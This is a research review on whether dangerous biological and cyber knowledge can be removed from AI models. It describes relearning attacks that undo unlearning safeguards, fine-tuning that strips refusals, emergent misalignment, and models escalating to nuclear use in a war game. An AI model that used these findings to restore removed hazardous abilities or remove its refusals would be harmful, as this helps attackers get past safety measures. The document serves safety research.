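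These experiments used models far smaller than the ones companies sell, and they measured success mainly with quiz questions. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, warns that a lower score on such a test does not show that a dangerous capability is gone. A model might fail an exam on pathogens and still be able to design something harmful. The review also cites a benchmark called SPIKE-Bench, on which how readily a model refused requests did little to predict the risk of the protein sequences it generated.

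Facts are probably easier to separate than skills because of where they appear in the training data. Only a few papers may describe the effect of a particular mutation, and a model hardly ever needs that detail for anything else, but debugging draws on almost all the code a model has read. Such overlap may be why RMU did so poorly in Lee and colleagues' arithmetic experiment, where the wanted and unwanted skills were closely related. Some skills can be separated, though. Shilov and colleagues removed a model's ability to use Spanish while largely preserving its English. A developer can label and isolate Spanish text, but hacking mostly has no separate text of its own.

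On this account, biology should separate better than cybersecurity, since the most dangerous biological knowledge sits in a specialised literature. Models can also check their own work faster in cybersecurity. Software tools can detect immediately whether a program has really crashed in a dangerous way. When Carlini and colleagues sent 112 bugs found by Opus 4.6 to Firefox, every one was real. A model that lacks some piece of hacking knowledge can therefore guess, run the program and guess again. Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos Preview a thousand times on OpenBSD for less than $20,000. A model can't fill gaps in its knowledge of biology this way, because somebody has to do the experiment.

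In Anthropic's viral-shell test, Mythos-class models predicted the effects of genetic changes better than specialised protein models did. Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company, had developed the candidate shells but not published them, so the models could not have looked up the results. If a model can work out such an answer by reasoning, filtering out the papers that contain it won't help much.

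This one test is limited evidence. Anthropic describes shell assembly as the simplest viral trait to predict in this setting, and predicting it is far from being able to design a virus that spreads. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* notes that models can solve some sequence-based tests with simple statistics, such as the length of a sequence or how often each genetic letter occurs. It is unclear whether this test could be solved that way.

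The test also involves transfer within biology. The models had presumably learned a lot of ordinary molecular biology, and that knowledge extended to a related problem with a possible harmful use. It doesn't follow that a model trained to write business software would acquire the same ability. A developer could still keep a model from helping with biological weapons by making it bad at all molecular biology. An accountant could use that model just as well as before, but it would be nearly useless to a drug company. Keeping domains separate looks easier than separating dangerous skills from useful ones within a domain.

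### Conventional and nuclear weapons

Some researchers have tested the original firebreak directly on AI models. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three commercial models play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in a crisis. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne adapted them from Herman Kahn's ladder and described them in words, without numbers.

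In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons. The exception was a game between two copies of GPT-5.2, which lasted forty turns and never went beyond nuclear signalling.

| Model | Reached tactical nuclear use | Reached strategic nuclear threats | Reached strategic nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% (once, by choice) |
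| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% (twice, by accident) |

The accidents were part of the design. A nuclear action had a 5–15% chance of coming out one to three rungs higher than the player intended, and the opponent could not tell when this happened.

All three models treated the step from conventional to nuclear weapons as a difference in kind, so they had evidently learned the idea of the firebreak, but they crossed it anyway. Payne argues that they placed their own firebreak higher, between limited nuclear use and general war, which is roughly the "some nuclears" limit that Schelling thought would not work. After a nuclear action of any kind, the other side de-escalated only 25% of the time. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

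The rules partly explain these results. On each turn, the side that had escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap, and using nuclear weapons against conventional forces brought an extra advantage. A side won outright once its lead was large enough. Escalation destroyed forces on both sides, but the game left out voters, allies and civilian deaths, so a model playing to win had good reason to use nuclear weapons. No people played under the same rules, so we don't know how much more cautious they would have been. However, Payne cites an earlier study in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

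The games show that general commercial models can reason fluently about nuclear coercion, so an army that uses one only for conventional planning gets that ability too. They also show that a model's restraint in one setting is poor evidence of restraint in another. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. The scenarios with deadlines also differed from the rest in other ways, so time pressure may not be the whole explanation. But an army that tested its planning model only in calm conditions could easily misjudge how it would behave in other conditions.

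The games can't show whether a conventional planning model would bring up nuclear weapons unprompted. Payne's models played heads of state choosing from a list that included nuclear strikes, whereas a logistics officer would ask a model how to supply a brigade and then decide what to do with the answer. A more relevant experiment would give models ordinary planning problems under pressure, leave nuclear weapons available but unmentioned, and compare the models' advice with that of human staff officers. Payne also acknowledges that 21 games is a small sample, and all three models are now out of date.

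Removing knowledge wouldn't help much in this case. The danger is a model's readiness to treat nuclear use as a reasonable next move, which it could learn from many books on strategy and diplomacy. Deleting everything about nuclear weapons might even make things worse, because the model would then give advice without understanding what was at risk.

### From test scores to the laboratory

A model that can answer hard questions about viruses may not be able to help someone grow one. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) places the Beam model among the best on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers laboratory methods and troubleshooting. But it cautions that the test does not measure success in a laboratory or how much a model improves a user's performance there. The evaluation used only the 107 questions, out of 279, that need no images.

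The best evidence on that gap comes from a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether AI models of mid-2025 helped 153 novices do a core set of biology tasks in a real laboratory. The models made no significant difference. Earlier hands-on studies had been short or had involved ten people or fewer. Hong and colleagues also registered their analysis plan before they knew which participants had used AI, so they could not have chosen a convenient analysis afterwards, and independent judges assessed the results.

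Frontier models have outperformed experts on tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting, but there is a serious objection to inferring danger directly from these scores. Novices may not know what to ask, or may be unable to carry out good advice in the lab. If so, biology has a kind of natural firebreak outside the model, which developers did not build and cannot maintain if better models start to weaken it.

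With only 153 participants, the trial could have missed a modest benefit, which might matter a good deal if many people tried. It also did not cover people with training. Anthropic explained its broad biology restrictions in June 2026 partly by its concern about well-resourced malicious actors, who could hire someone with the practical skills that novices lack. That person would mainly want help with design and troubleshooting, where models are strongest.

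Models have also changed since mid-2025. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5, using protein-design tools without human help, matched or beat skilled human operators at designing proteins. It chose where on the target a protein should bind, ran the software, recovered from its own failures, and produced strong drug candidates for nine of the fourteen targets. This is very different from a novice asking a chatbot what to do next, though someone still has to make and test the proteins. Repeating Hong and colleagues' trial with current models, and with trained biologists as well as novices, would show how much laboratory work still limits people.

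## Whether removed knowledge stays removed

Separating dangerous knowledge from useful knowledge achieves little if the dangerous part comes back. Researchers call this relearning, and they usually check for it by fine-tuning the model again and repeating the test it failed after unlearning. They often measure the retraining in steps, each of which is one update to the weights based on a batch of text. The threat is greatest for open-weight models, which anyone can fine-tune, but some unlearned knowledge comes back without any retraining, so even people who can only send prompts may be able to recover it.

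### Early failures

In 2023 Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open model from Meta, to forget the Harry Potter books. They had GPT-4 rate how familiar the model seemed with the books, and its score was 77% lower than the original's. Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, gave the same model harder tests. The forgetting carried over to Spanish and Russian, and jailbreaks recovered only a little of the lost familiarity. But the model answered trivia questions about as well as the original. On easy questions, the researchers could read the right answer from its activations as often as from the original's. When they fine-tuned it on 8,000 sentences from the books, about a tenth of the text, its familiarity score came close to the original's. Eldan and Russinovich had trained the model to avoid words peculiar to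 the books, and the familiarity score measured almost exactly that.

The retraining result had a weakness, because sentences from the books also teach a model about the books. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test that avoids this. They collected facts that nobody could infer from one another, such as the years of twentieth-century events, and applied unlearning to all of them. Then they retrained the model on four-fifths of the facts and tested it on the rest. Learning when one event happened doesn't reveal when another did, so any improvement on the held-back facts must come from knowledge still in the weights. They measured it as a ratio:

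$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model on the held-back facts after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model on the same facts after the same retraining}}$$

Deeb and Roger tested three unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B, including RMU, which scrambles a model's activations for hazardous text. Retraining on 628 facts gave a recovery rate of at least 88% for all three. This somewhat overstates the recovery, because guessing alone gets a quarter of the questions right. If the original model scored 65%, a rate of 88% would mean that about four-fifths of its knowledge above guessing had returned. Even when Deeb and Roger applied RMU so strongly that the model's accuracy on other questions fell to 25%, retraining brought back most of the facts it was supposed to have lost.

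The one exception was invented birthdays that the model had first been taught by fine-tuning. Two of the three methods removed these well, with recovery rates below 35%, close to the best score of 31.2% for a model that had never seen the birthdays. Facts that a model learns late may be easier to remove, so experiments on invented facts can make unlearning look more reliable than it is for knowledge from the original training.

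Other researchers recovered knowledge with less effort. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024) reports that retraining on harmless data undid both RMU and another method. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment in which Łucki and colleagues altered an unlearned model's activations without changing its weights. The model's score on the biology part of WMDP, the multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, returned to 64.7%, compared with 64.4% before unlearning.

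Some developers responded by trying to make unlearning resist retraining. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced TAR, a method that first makes the model unlearn the hazardous knowledge and then trains it further so that fine-tuning is less likely to restore that knowledge. The paper describes TAR as the first method to remain robust under its tests of 28 attacks of up to 5,000 steps each.

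In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) found that 20 of the 28 biology attacks in the original tests of TAR were the same attack on the same data with different settings. They reran three of the attacks five times each, for 1,000 steps per run, changing only the random seed. Two of the three had been rated complete failures in the original tests. In the reruns, each of the three raised the model's WMDP biology score above 60% at least once, close to its score before TAR. An attacker can try several times and needs to succeed only once, so an average over many attempts is a poor measure of safety.

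Small changes to the test also changed the results. An early version of the TAR model scored about 25% on WMDP in the standard format but more than 45% when Qi and colleagues put the same questions in the model's usual chat format. A later version fixed this but became oversensitive to harmless biology questions. Most damagingly, fine-tuning the model only on the harmless text that TAR was designed to leave alone restored most of its WMDP score, even though that text could not have taught it the missing answers. TAR's resistance seems to have come largely from making retraining unstable at the start.

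Qi and colleagues found similar problems with RepNoise, a safeguard against harmful answers. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) has since confirmed how much chance affects tests of RepNoise. In one attack, the model's harmfulness score ranged from 16 to 44 depending on the random seed.

### Filtered models under retraining

Data filtering should do better, since retraining can't uncover knowledge that a model never had. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning their filtered 6.9-billion-weight models on the biology papers in WMDP's forget set. They made two passes through the set, about 305 million tokens over some 10,000 steps. Filtering withstood more than ten times as much retraining as the best safeguards that developers add after training, which usually fail within a few hundred steps.

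Filtering also withstood fine-tuning that wasn't meant to weaken safeguards. This matters because businesses often fine-tune models on their own documents. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on ordinary Wikipedia text, the models' scores on hazardous knowledge didn't change. Circuit breaking, a safeguard similar to RMU, quickly stopped working under the same fine-tuning.

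But 10,000 steps is not many. O'Brien and colleagues concede that somebody who can run a hundred steps can almost certainly run a few thousand more at little extra cost. They expect finding suitable text to be a bigger obstacle. They note that more than $200,000 was spent on WMDP, and argue that truly dangerous material would take more expertise to collect. This is only partly convincing, because much of that money presumably paid experts to write and check questions, and the text came from published papers. The argument is stronger for information that is secret, or so scattered that only an expert would recognise its importance.

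The results also come from fairly weak models. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training their unfiltered model once it passed 50% on the WMDP biology questions.

### When the model can look things up

A filtered model can still use hazardous information in its prompt, as O'Brien and colleagues found when they supplied abstracts of biology papers. Their test had 1,000 questions, written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that an expert could answer from memory but a non-expert could answer only with the abstract. Circuit breaking stopped models from using the abstracts, because it disrupts a model's handling of hazardous text wherever the text comes from. A filtered model with circuit breaking resisted both retraining and supplied text when the researchers tried them separately, but none of their defences withstood the two together.

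This weakness matters far more now that models search the web and use tools. If the hazardous information is online, an agent can find what the filter removed and add it to its own prompt. A company that hosts its model can block some searches or check the results, but it can't do that for an open-weight model, because the user chooses the tools.

Filtering could still slow an agent down. A model with no knowledge of a subject may fail to search for the right things or to catch errors in a source. One test would be to give a filtered and an unfiltered model the same search tool and the same long task, then compare the results. Researchers have begun to test unlearning under more realistic conditions. *K-Bench* (2026), for example, evaluates thirteen unlearning methods in models deployed as agents. It points out that many methods rely on the assumption that a question-and-answer test is enough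 to reveal any remaining knowledge.

### Relearning from harmless data

Retraining on harmless text can restore unlearned knowledge, even when the text is unrelated to the forgotten subject. In an earlier benchmark, BLUR, text more closely related to the subject restored more. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) points out that BLUR's sets of text differed in size, so models trained for more steps on the larger sets. When the researchers gave every set the same number of steps and recorded the best result along the way, most of the difference disappeared. For the Harry Potter material, even "Lorem ipsum" placeholder text restored about as much as text about Harry Potter.

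They suspected that sentence structure mattered more than topic. To test this they used TOFU, a collection of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. They took a version of Llama-2-7B that had learned all of it and made the model forget ten authors. They then retrained it in one of two ways and asked for the forgotten authors' full names. One set of retraining questions was about the same authors but asked for other things, such as their birthplaces. The other asked for full names in the same wording as the test but was about different authors. Yoon and colleagues measured the similarity between two sentences as:

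$$\text{Sim}(s_1, s_2) = 1 - \frac{d(s_1, s_2)}{\max(|s_1|, |s_2|)}$$

Here $d$ is the smallest number of single-character changes needed to turn one sentence into the other, and $|s|$ is a sentence's length. The questions with the same wording averaged a similarity of 0.45 to the test, and the questions about the same authors averaged 0.23.

Under all three unlearning methods, retraining on similarly worded questions recovered more of the names than retraining on text about the same authors. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, which trains a model to predict the unwanted text badly, the similarly worded questions recovered names after a few steps of retraining, while text about the same authors recovered none even after many. Yoon and colleagues reduced the recovery by rephrasing the forget set in many different ways before unlearning, which also made the forgetting faster.

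The main experiment used facts the model had learned through fine-tuning, the kind that Deeb and Roger found easier to remove. The effect of wording may therefore differ for knowledge from the original training. But Pan and Wang found something similar for hazardous biology without any retraining, by holding a short conversation with an unlearned model before asking it a WMDP question. Versions of Llama-3-8B unlearned with common methods recovered some knowledge even after a conversation on an unrelated subject. With Zephyr, another open model, earlier multiple-choice questions had the larger effect, and a related topic added to it.

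Pan and Wang also asked models to reconsider their answers without telling them whether the answers were right. Reconsidering raised the Llama model's score from 25.0% to 41.5% after unlearning by gradient ascent, and from 24.9% to 47.8% after unlearning by negative preference optimisation. It did not improve the original model's score. With RMU, the score stayed at about 27%, though again mainly because the model seldom changed its answers. Stronger unlearning with the other methods also reduced recovery, and those models changed their answers less often as well.

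### Suppression and erasure

Most of these researchers attribute the failures to unlearning suppressing knowledge but leaving it in the weights. The best evidence is that knowledge comes back when nothing in the new data could have taught it. Deeb and Roger's held-back facts, TAR's harmless text and Pan and Wang's requests to reconsider all provide such evidence. By contrast, harmless fine-tuning had no effect on O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models, which had never learned the hazardous material.

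Two papers from 2026 try to explain where the suppression happens. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, analysed the activations of Llama-3.1-8B. A model's activations vary a great deal in a few directions, which the researchers call dominant components, and only slightly in the many others, the minor components. Unlearning mostly changed the dominant components, and retraining often reversed more than 90% of that change. The minor components were much slower to return. A simplified mathematical analysis gives the share of the change that retraining reverses in direction $k$:

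$$\text{recovery}_k \approx 1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T}$$

The variance $\sigma_k^2$ measures how much the activations vary in that direction, $T$ is the number of retraining steps and $c$ is a constant. If the variance is a hundred times smaller, the same recovery takes a hundred times as many steps.

Xiao and colleagues therefore developed minor component unlearning (MCU), which leaves the dominant components out of the unlearning objective. They combined it with RMU and with MLP Breaking, another way of disrupting activations. They also tried it alongside CIR, an earlier technique that removes dominant components from each weight update. Following Deeb and Roger, they retrained the models on 80% of the forgotten questions and tested them on the rest. The original model scored 57.6% on WMDP's cybersecurity questions and 65.1% on MMLU, the test of general knowledge.

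| Method | Cybersecurity after unlearning | Cybersecurity after retraining | General knowledge after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% | 52.8% |
| RMU with MCU | 28.8% | 53.9% | 49.3% |
| RMU with CIR | 28.0% | 50.5% | 64.1% |
| RMU with CIR and MCU | 31.7% | 43.3% | 64.7% |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3% | 55.8% | 61.8% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% | 65.0% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 25.9% | 31.6% | 64.7% |

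The best combination kept accuracy within seven points of guessing after retraining and hardly affected general knowledge, a large improvement on RMU. But MCU did little without CIR, and CIR accounted for most of the gain when combined with MLP Breaking.

Li and colleagues instead attribute the return of removed knowledge to weights that unlearning has turned into suppressors, which later fine-tuning easily disturbs. They tested FDCU, an unlearning method meant to keep such suppressors from forming, by retraining each unlearned model on a fifth of the forget set. With Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, FDCU's biology score rose only from 30.9% to 31.5%, while gradient ascent's rose from 36.7% to 42.3%. Gradient ascent's scores rose more on Llama-3-8B, from 37.6% to 52.4% in biology and from 35.4% to 59.6% in cybersecurity.

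FDCU's advantage over existing methods is smaller than this suggests. On Qwen, CIR alone scored 32.3% in biology after the same retraining, and FDCU's unlearning objective for hazardous facts comes from CIR. The experiment therefore only weakly supports the theory about suppressors. The two explanations could also both be true, since one describes the activations and the other the weights.

These are the most encouraging results so far for unlearning after training. But TAR also looked strong until others attacked it, and no single attack tests every way unlearning can fail. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) found that methods such as negative preference optimisation are generally better at resisting retraining on the forgotten subject, while methods such as RMU are better at resisting unrelated fine-tuning.

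### Models of genes and proteins

Some models are trained on biological sequences instead of ordinary text. Scientists use them to predict how a protein will behave or to design new proteins, and developers usually publish the weights. Several of these models were trained on filtered data. The developers of Evo 2, a DNA model, left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include plants, animals and people.

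In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the seven-billion-weight version of Evo 2 on some of the viruses missing from its training data. They then measured how well it predicted the sequence of a closely related virus they had held back. After 50 steps, which took less than an hour on one data-centre chip, it predicted that virus as well as it predicted harmless DNA from its original training. Recovery was much weaker for more distant relatives. In one virus family, 1,000 steps reduced the model's uncertainty by about 20%, which still left it worse than on harmless DNA. In another, 2,000 steps made no significant difference.

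Wei and colleagues also tested whether Evo 2 could predict the effects of mutations. Fine-tuning for about 29 chip-hours raised the correlation between its predictions and laboratory measurements from 0.034 to 0.164. That is still a weak correlation, but it approached the performance of ESM-2, a protein model whose developers had not filtered out these viruses. More worryingly, a simple statistical model trained on Evo 2's activations, without any fine-tuning of Evo 2, predicted the effects of mutations about as well as unfiltered models did. Evo 2 had apparently learned enough general biology to be informative about viruses excluded from its training data.

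Nobody had trained an unfiltered copy of Evo 2, so nobody could tell how much knowledge the filter had removed. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by training matched models from scratch, with and without viral proteins in the training data. They used the ESM-2 design in five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights.

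Filtering worked, and worked better on larger models. From the smallest model size to the largest, correlation on the mutation test for viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering but only 0.071 with it. For other proteins, it rose by about 0.23 either way. But the loss was very uneven across virus families. In the largest model, a single family accounted for roughly 78% of the lost ability to predict viral sequences, while performance on the mutation test barely fell for some others.

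Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored almost all of the lost performance. The most expensive case, a model with three billion weights, took 12 to 20 hours on one chip and cost $47 to $79. Fine-tuning also made the models slightly worse at non-viral proteins, but this loss was tiny compared with the gain.

### What counts as durable

The number of training steps needed to restore an ability is a poor measure of how durable its removal is, because each step costs more on a larger model and gets cheaper every year. A better measure is the cost of restoring the ability relative to the cost of learning it from scratch. "From scratch" can mean two things, so this comparison can be used to answer two different questions.

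One test of unlearning is to teach the subject again to the unlearned model and compare its speed with that of a similar model that never learned the subject. If the unlearned model is no faster, the knowledge is gone, but if it is much faster, some of the knowledge was still there. Lee and colleagues made this comparison in their Korean experiment. Models trained on filtered data largely pass this test by design, apart from whatever the filter missed.

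The cost of breaking a safeguard can also be compared with the cost of training the whole model. *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats the training cost as a ceiling, because nobody would pay more to break a safeguard than to train an equivalent model. Breaking current safeguards costs far less. O'Brien and colleagues' retraining used 305 million tokens, less than 0.1% of the 550 billion used in the original training. By the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, training Maiwald and colleagues' largest model would cost roughly $19,000 at their prices. Restoring its performance on viral proteins cost less than 0.5% of that.

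Undoing O'Brien and colleagues' filter costs little, about $50 according to Maiwald and colleagues or about $200 according to the forum post. The two estimates probably differ in whether they take the 17 hours of computing that O'Brien and colleagues reported to cover all four of their retraining runs or just one. The low cost also limits what unlearning can achieve. At best, unlearning would make a model of that size equivalent to one never trained on the material, and training such a model on it costs at most a few hundred dollars once someone has the text. A stronger safeguard would have to make the model harder to train on the material, as TAR tried to do.

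Larger models might be better protected. Nobody had published measurements of how the computing needed to break a safeguard grows with a model's size when the forum post appeared, but Maiwald and colleagues have since done so for protein models. Going from 150 million to 650 million weights raised the computing needed for recovery by a factor of 9 to 16. A similar increase, from 650 million to 3 billion, raised it by a factor of only 3 to 6, roughly in proportion to size. If the computing needed for language models also grew in proportion to size, undoing a filter like O'Brien and colleagues' on a model with a trillion weights would cost roughly $7,000 to $29,000. This is a long extrapolation from small models, and larger models may need fewer examples to learn the same thing.

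Any such cost will also fall. Based on estimates from Epoch AI, the forum post assumes that computing costs fall by a factor of 1.4 each year from better hardware alone, and by a factor of about 4.2 when better algorithms are included. For a safeguard to still cost more than $10,000 to break after three years, it would have to cost about $27,000 to break today if only hardware improves, and more than $700,000 if algorithms improve too. Even then, $10,000 might not deter a group that can afford to make a biological weapon in a laboratory.

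## Whether a model tuned for one domain stays within it

Attackers can use fine-tuning to restore abilities that a developer removed, but developers also use it to build the specialised variants they offer to approved customers. A variant for biologists would make a good firebreak if it were capable in biology and little else. But today's variants keep nearly all of the general model's abilities, and companies have published very little about whether fine-tuning for one field changes how a model behaves in others.

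### What fine-tuning leaves in place

Fine-tuning a model on biology changes its weights to improve its answers to the biology examples. No step in that process removes the model's knowledge of French or computer networks. Careless training can damage other skills, but developers try to prevent this because biologists also want the model to write code and read spreadsheets.

Low-rank adaptation, a cheap and common method of fine-tuning, shows how little needs to change. It freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to some of them:

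$$W' = W + BA$$

Here $W$ is one table of the original weights, $W'$ is the table the variant uses, and $B$ and $A$ are much smaller tables that training fills in. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If $B$ has 16 columns and $A$ has 16 rows, together they contain about 131,000, less than 1% as many. A variant made this way is the general model plus a correction, and anyone who has both can remove the correction.

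OpenAI trained its biology variant incrementally from GPT-5.5, and the variant's abilities outside biology are "comparable to GPT-5.5", according to the *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026). OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind* advertises GPT-5.5's skill at coding and using tools as part of the product.

A criminal who took over a Rosalind account would therefore get GPT-5.5's hacking skills too. Like GPT-5.5, the variant is trained to refuse clearly malicious cyber requests, and OpenAI monitors accounts for misuse. But OpenAI relies mainly on vetting customers, and does not give the variant the automated monitors that block unsafe answers in real time on its flagship models. The biology variant may therefore be less well guarded against hackers than the public model. Anthropic avoids this gap by leaving its cyber classifiers on for approved biologists.

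Even in its own field, a variant may differ from the general model more in willingness than in skill. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) compares GPT-5.6-Cyber with GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model it came from. The variant was better at turning known flaws into exploits on one test, and at finding new flaws and judging their severity. Sol was better on a harder exploit test with the standard limit of 300 turns, and at an open-ended search for flaws, a result OpenAI attributes to the variant's sometimes shorter reports. The difference in willingness is much larger, with the variant complying with advanced cyber requests far more often than Sol. An attacker who fully jailbroke Sol would probably get most of what the variant can do, so keeping the two sets of weights separate adds less protection than it might seem to.

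### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can also change a model's behaviour on subjects that the training data never mention. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned several models on coding requests answered with insecure code. The models then wrote insecure code, but they also gave toxic and harmful answers in conversations unrelated to programming, an effect the researchers called emergent misalignment. On eight open-ended questions, the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original almost never did. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model for programmers.

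Betley and colleagues also ran two controls. Training on secure code did not cause the effect, and neither did training on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching. The effect therefore depended on the apparent purpose of the answer as well as the flaws in the code. This is mildly reassuring about cyber variants, which presumably learn from a lot of exploit code, because a developer can make the legitimate purpose clear in the training examples. But a classroom exercise is very different from an attack on a working system, so a developer would still have to test the finished variant.

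Turner and colleagues soon produced the effect with different data, using bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless recommendations about extreme sports. They also showed that low-rank adaptation is enough to cause it, according to *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026).

These experiments measured how models behave rather than what they can do. A model that starts recommending violence after training on insecure code has not learned any virology. Emergent misalignment is therefore little evidence that dangerous skills spread between domains, but it does show that training in one domain can affect behavior in others.

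### Why the effect spreads and how far

One popular explanation is that training teaches the model to play a bad character. On this account, a model that has learned from ordinary text how malicious people talk can fit the insecure code most easily by acting like one of them, and it then does so everywhere. Wang and colleagues found features inside models that seemed to correspond to such a persona. Soligo and colleagues reported that models trained on different harmful datasets developed similar directions in their activations. They reduced one model's misbehaviour using a direction taken from another. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* instead treats the effect as an erosion of the model's earlier safety training.

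Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute the persona explanation. They argue that the bad behaviour spreads as any learned behaviour does, mostly to prompts that resemble the training data. They measured the resemblance in the original model, before any harmful training:

$$d(p) = 1 - \cos\left(h(p),\ \bar{h}_{\text{train}}\right)$$

Here $h(p)$ is the vector of activations in a middle layer at the end of prompt $p$, and $\bar{h}_{\text{train}}$ is its average over the training prompts. The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point the same way, so a small $d$ means the model represents the prompt much as it represents the training data.

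They tested the fine-tuned models on 822 real user prompts that could plausibly receive a harmful answer, and another AI model scored how evil each response was. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average correlation between distance and evil was −0.73, where −1 would mean that more distant prompts always received less evil answers. The original models showed almost no such pattern. The researchers averaged scores over groups of up to 20 neighbouring prompts, so distance probably predicts the answer to a single prompt less well. The AI model's scores also correlated only moderately with human judges' scores, at about 0.6.

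If this account is right, developers could estimate which subjects a variant's training will affect before they train it. But closeness inside a model does not always match what people mean by a domain. The format of the data also mattered. When the Chicago team presented the same content as requests for code instead of requests for advice, misalignment fell by about half on average. The supposedly shared direction also depended on format. In one model, the directions from medical and financial advice had a similarity of 0.77, compared with −0.04 for those from medical advice and insecure code. Using the insecure-code direction to correct the medical model made it worse. Developers therefore can't rely on a single internal warning sign for every variant.

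Replications have given mixed results. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion weights. The effect tended to be stronger in larger models, which is worrying because the leading commercial models are large. But size can't be the whole explanation, since the Chicago team produced the effect in models with 14 to 32 billion weights. The choice of data and the definition of "consistent" probably account for some of the difference.

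The same study provides the best evidence that developers can limit the spread. Models usually learned the intended task before they became misaligned, so stopping training early avoided the problem in most cases and kept over 90% of task performance. Customers who fine-tune a model through a company's interface often can't inspect it partway through training, but they can use a lower learning rate, which makes each update to the weights smaller. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of task performance. A developer has to measure behaviour outside the domain to know whether either remedy has worked.

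Reversing the effect afterwards may be harder than it looks. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples at first seemed to realign a misaligned model almost immediately, but this result depended largely on a difference in response length. Once the researchers equalized the lengths, they could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again. A variant that passes its safety tests could therefore fail them after the next round of fine-tuning.

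### Weakened refusals

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the training data is harmless. In 2023, Qi and colleagues found that models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo complied with more harmful requests after fine-tuning on ordinary instructions. Stronger safeguards such as TAR and circuit breaking later turned out to have the same weakness.

Further training can remove almost all of a model's refusals. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI researchers rewarded the company's open-weight model gpt-oss for complying with unsafe prompts. Its refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, and its general abilities, including its score on a graduate-level science exam, held up. It therefore seems that a developer can remove refusals without weakening the model's other skills. This makes it easy to build a variant for vetted professionals,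 but a developer could also easily remove more refusals than intended.

### Training gpt-oss to be dangerous

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues studied how dangerous an attacker could make the model, and they removed its refusals as part of that study. They assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and millions of dollars' worth of computing time, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch. They used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods, which reward a model for good answers, to train one version for biology and another for cybersecurity. They compared these versions with OpenAI's closed model o3 and, in biology, with the open models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

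| | Biology version | Cybersecurity version |
|---|---|---|
| Extra training | Expert questions, laboratory protocols with deliberate errors, web browsing | 264 hacking puzzles, with a computer terminal and web browsing |
| Compared with o3 | One point ahead on one internal test and behind on the others; about equal on outside tests | Level or behind on every test |
| Compared with other open models | Generally the best, often by a small margin | Not compared |
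| Main remaining weakness | Finding errors in laboratory protocols, where it stayed below experts | Poor use of time and tools, and giving up too early |

Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding a web browser. The cyber training achieved very little. Scores on professional-level puzzles rose only within the margin of error, and no version completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. The cyber version had been trained with a browser, but 74% of the time it didn't try to use it. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the failures to weak general ability at long tasks, which the model's earlier training had already covered extensively, and a few hundred hacking puzzles could not make up for that weakness. Extra training in one domain seems to add little when the missing skill is general, so a much stronger general model might become dangerous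 in cybersecurity without special training, as Mythos Preview later did.

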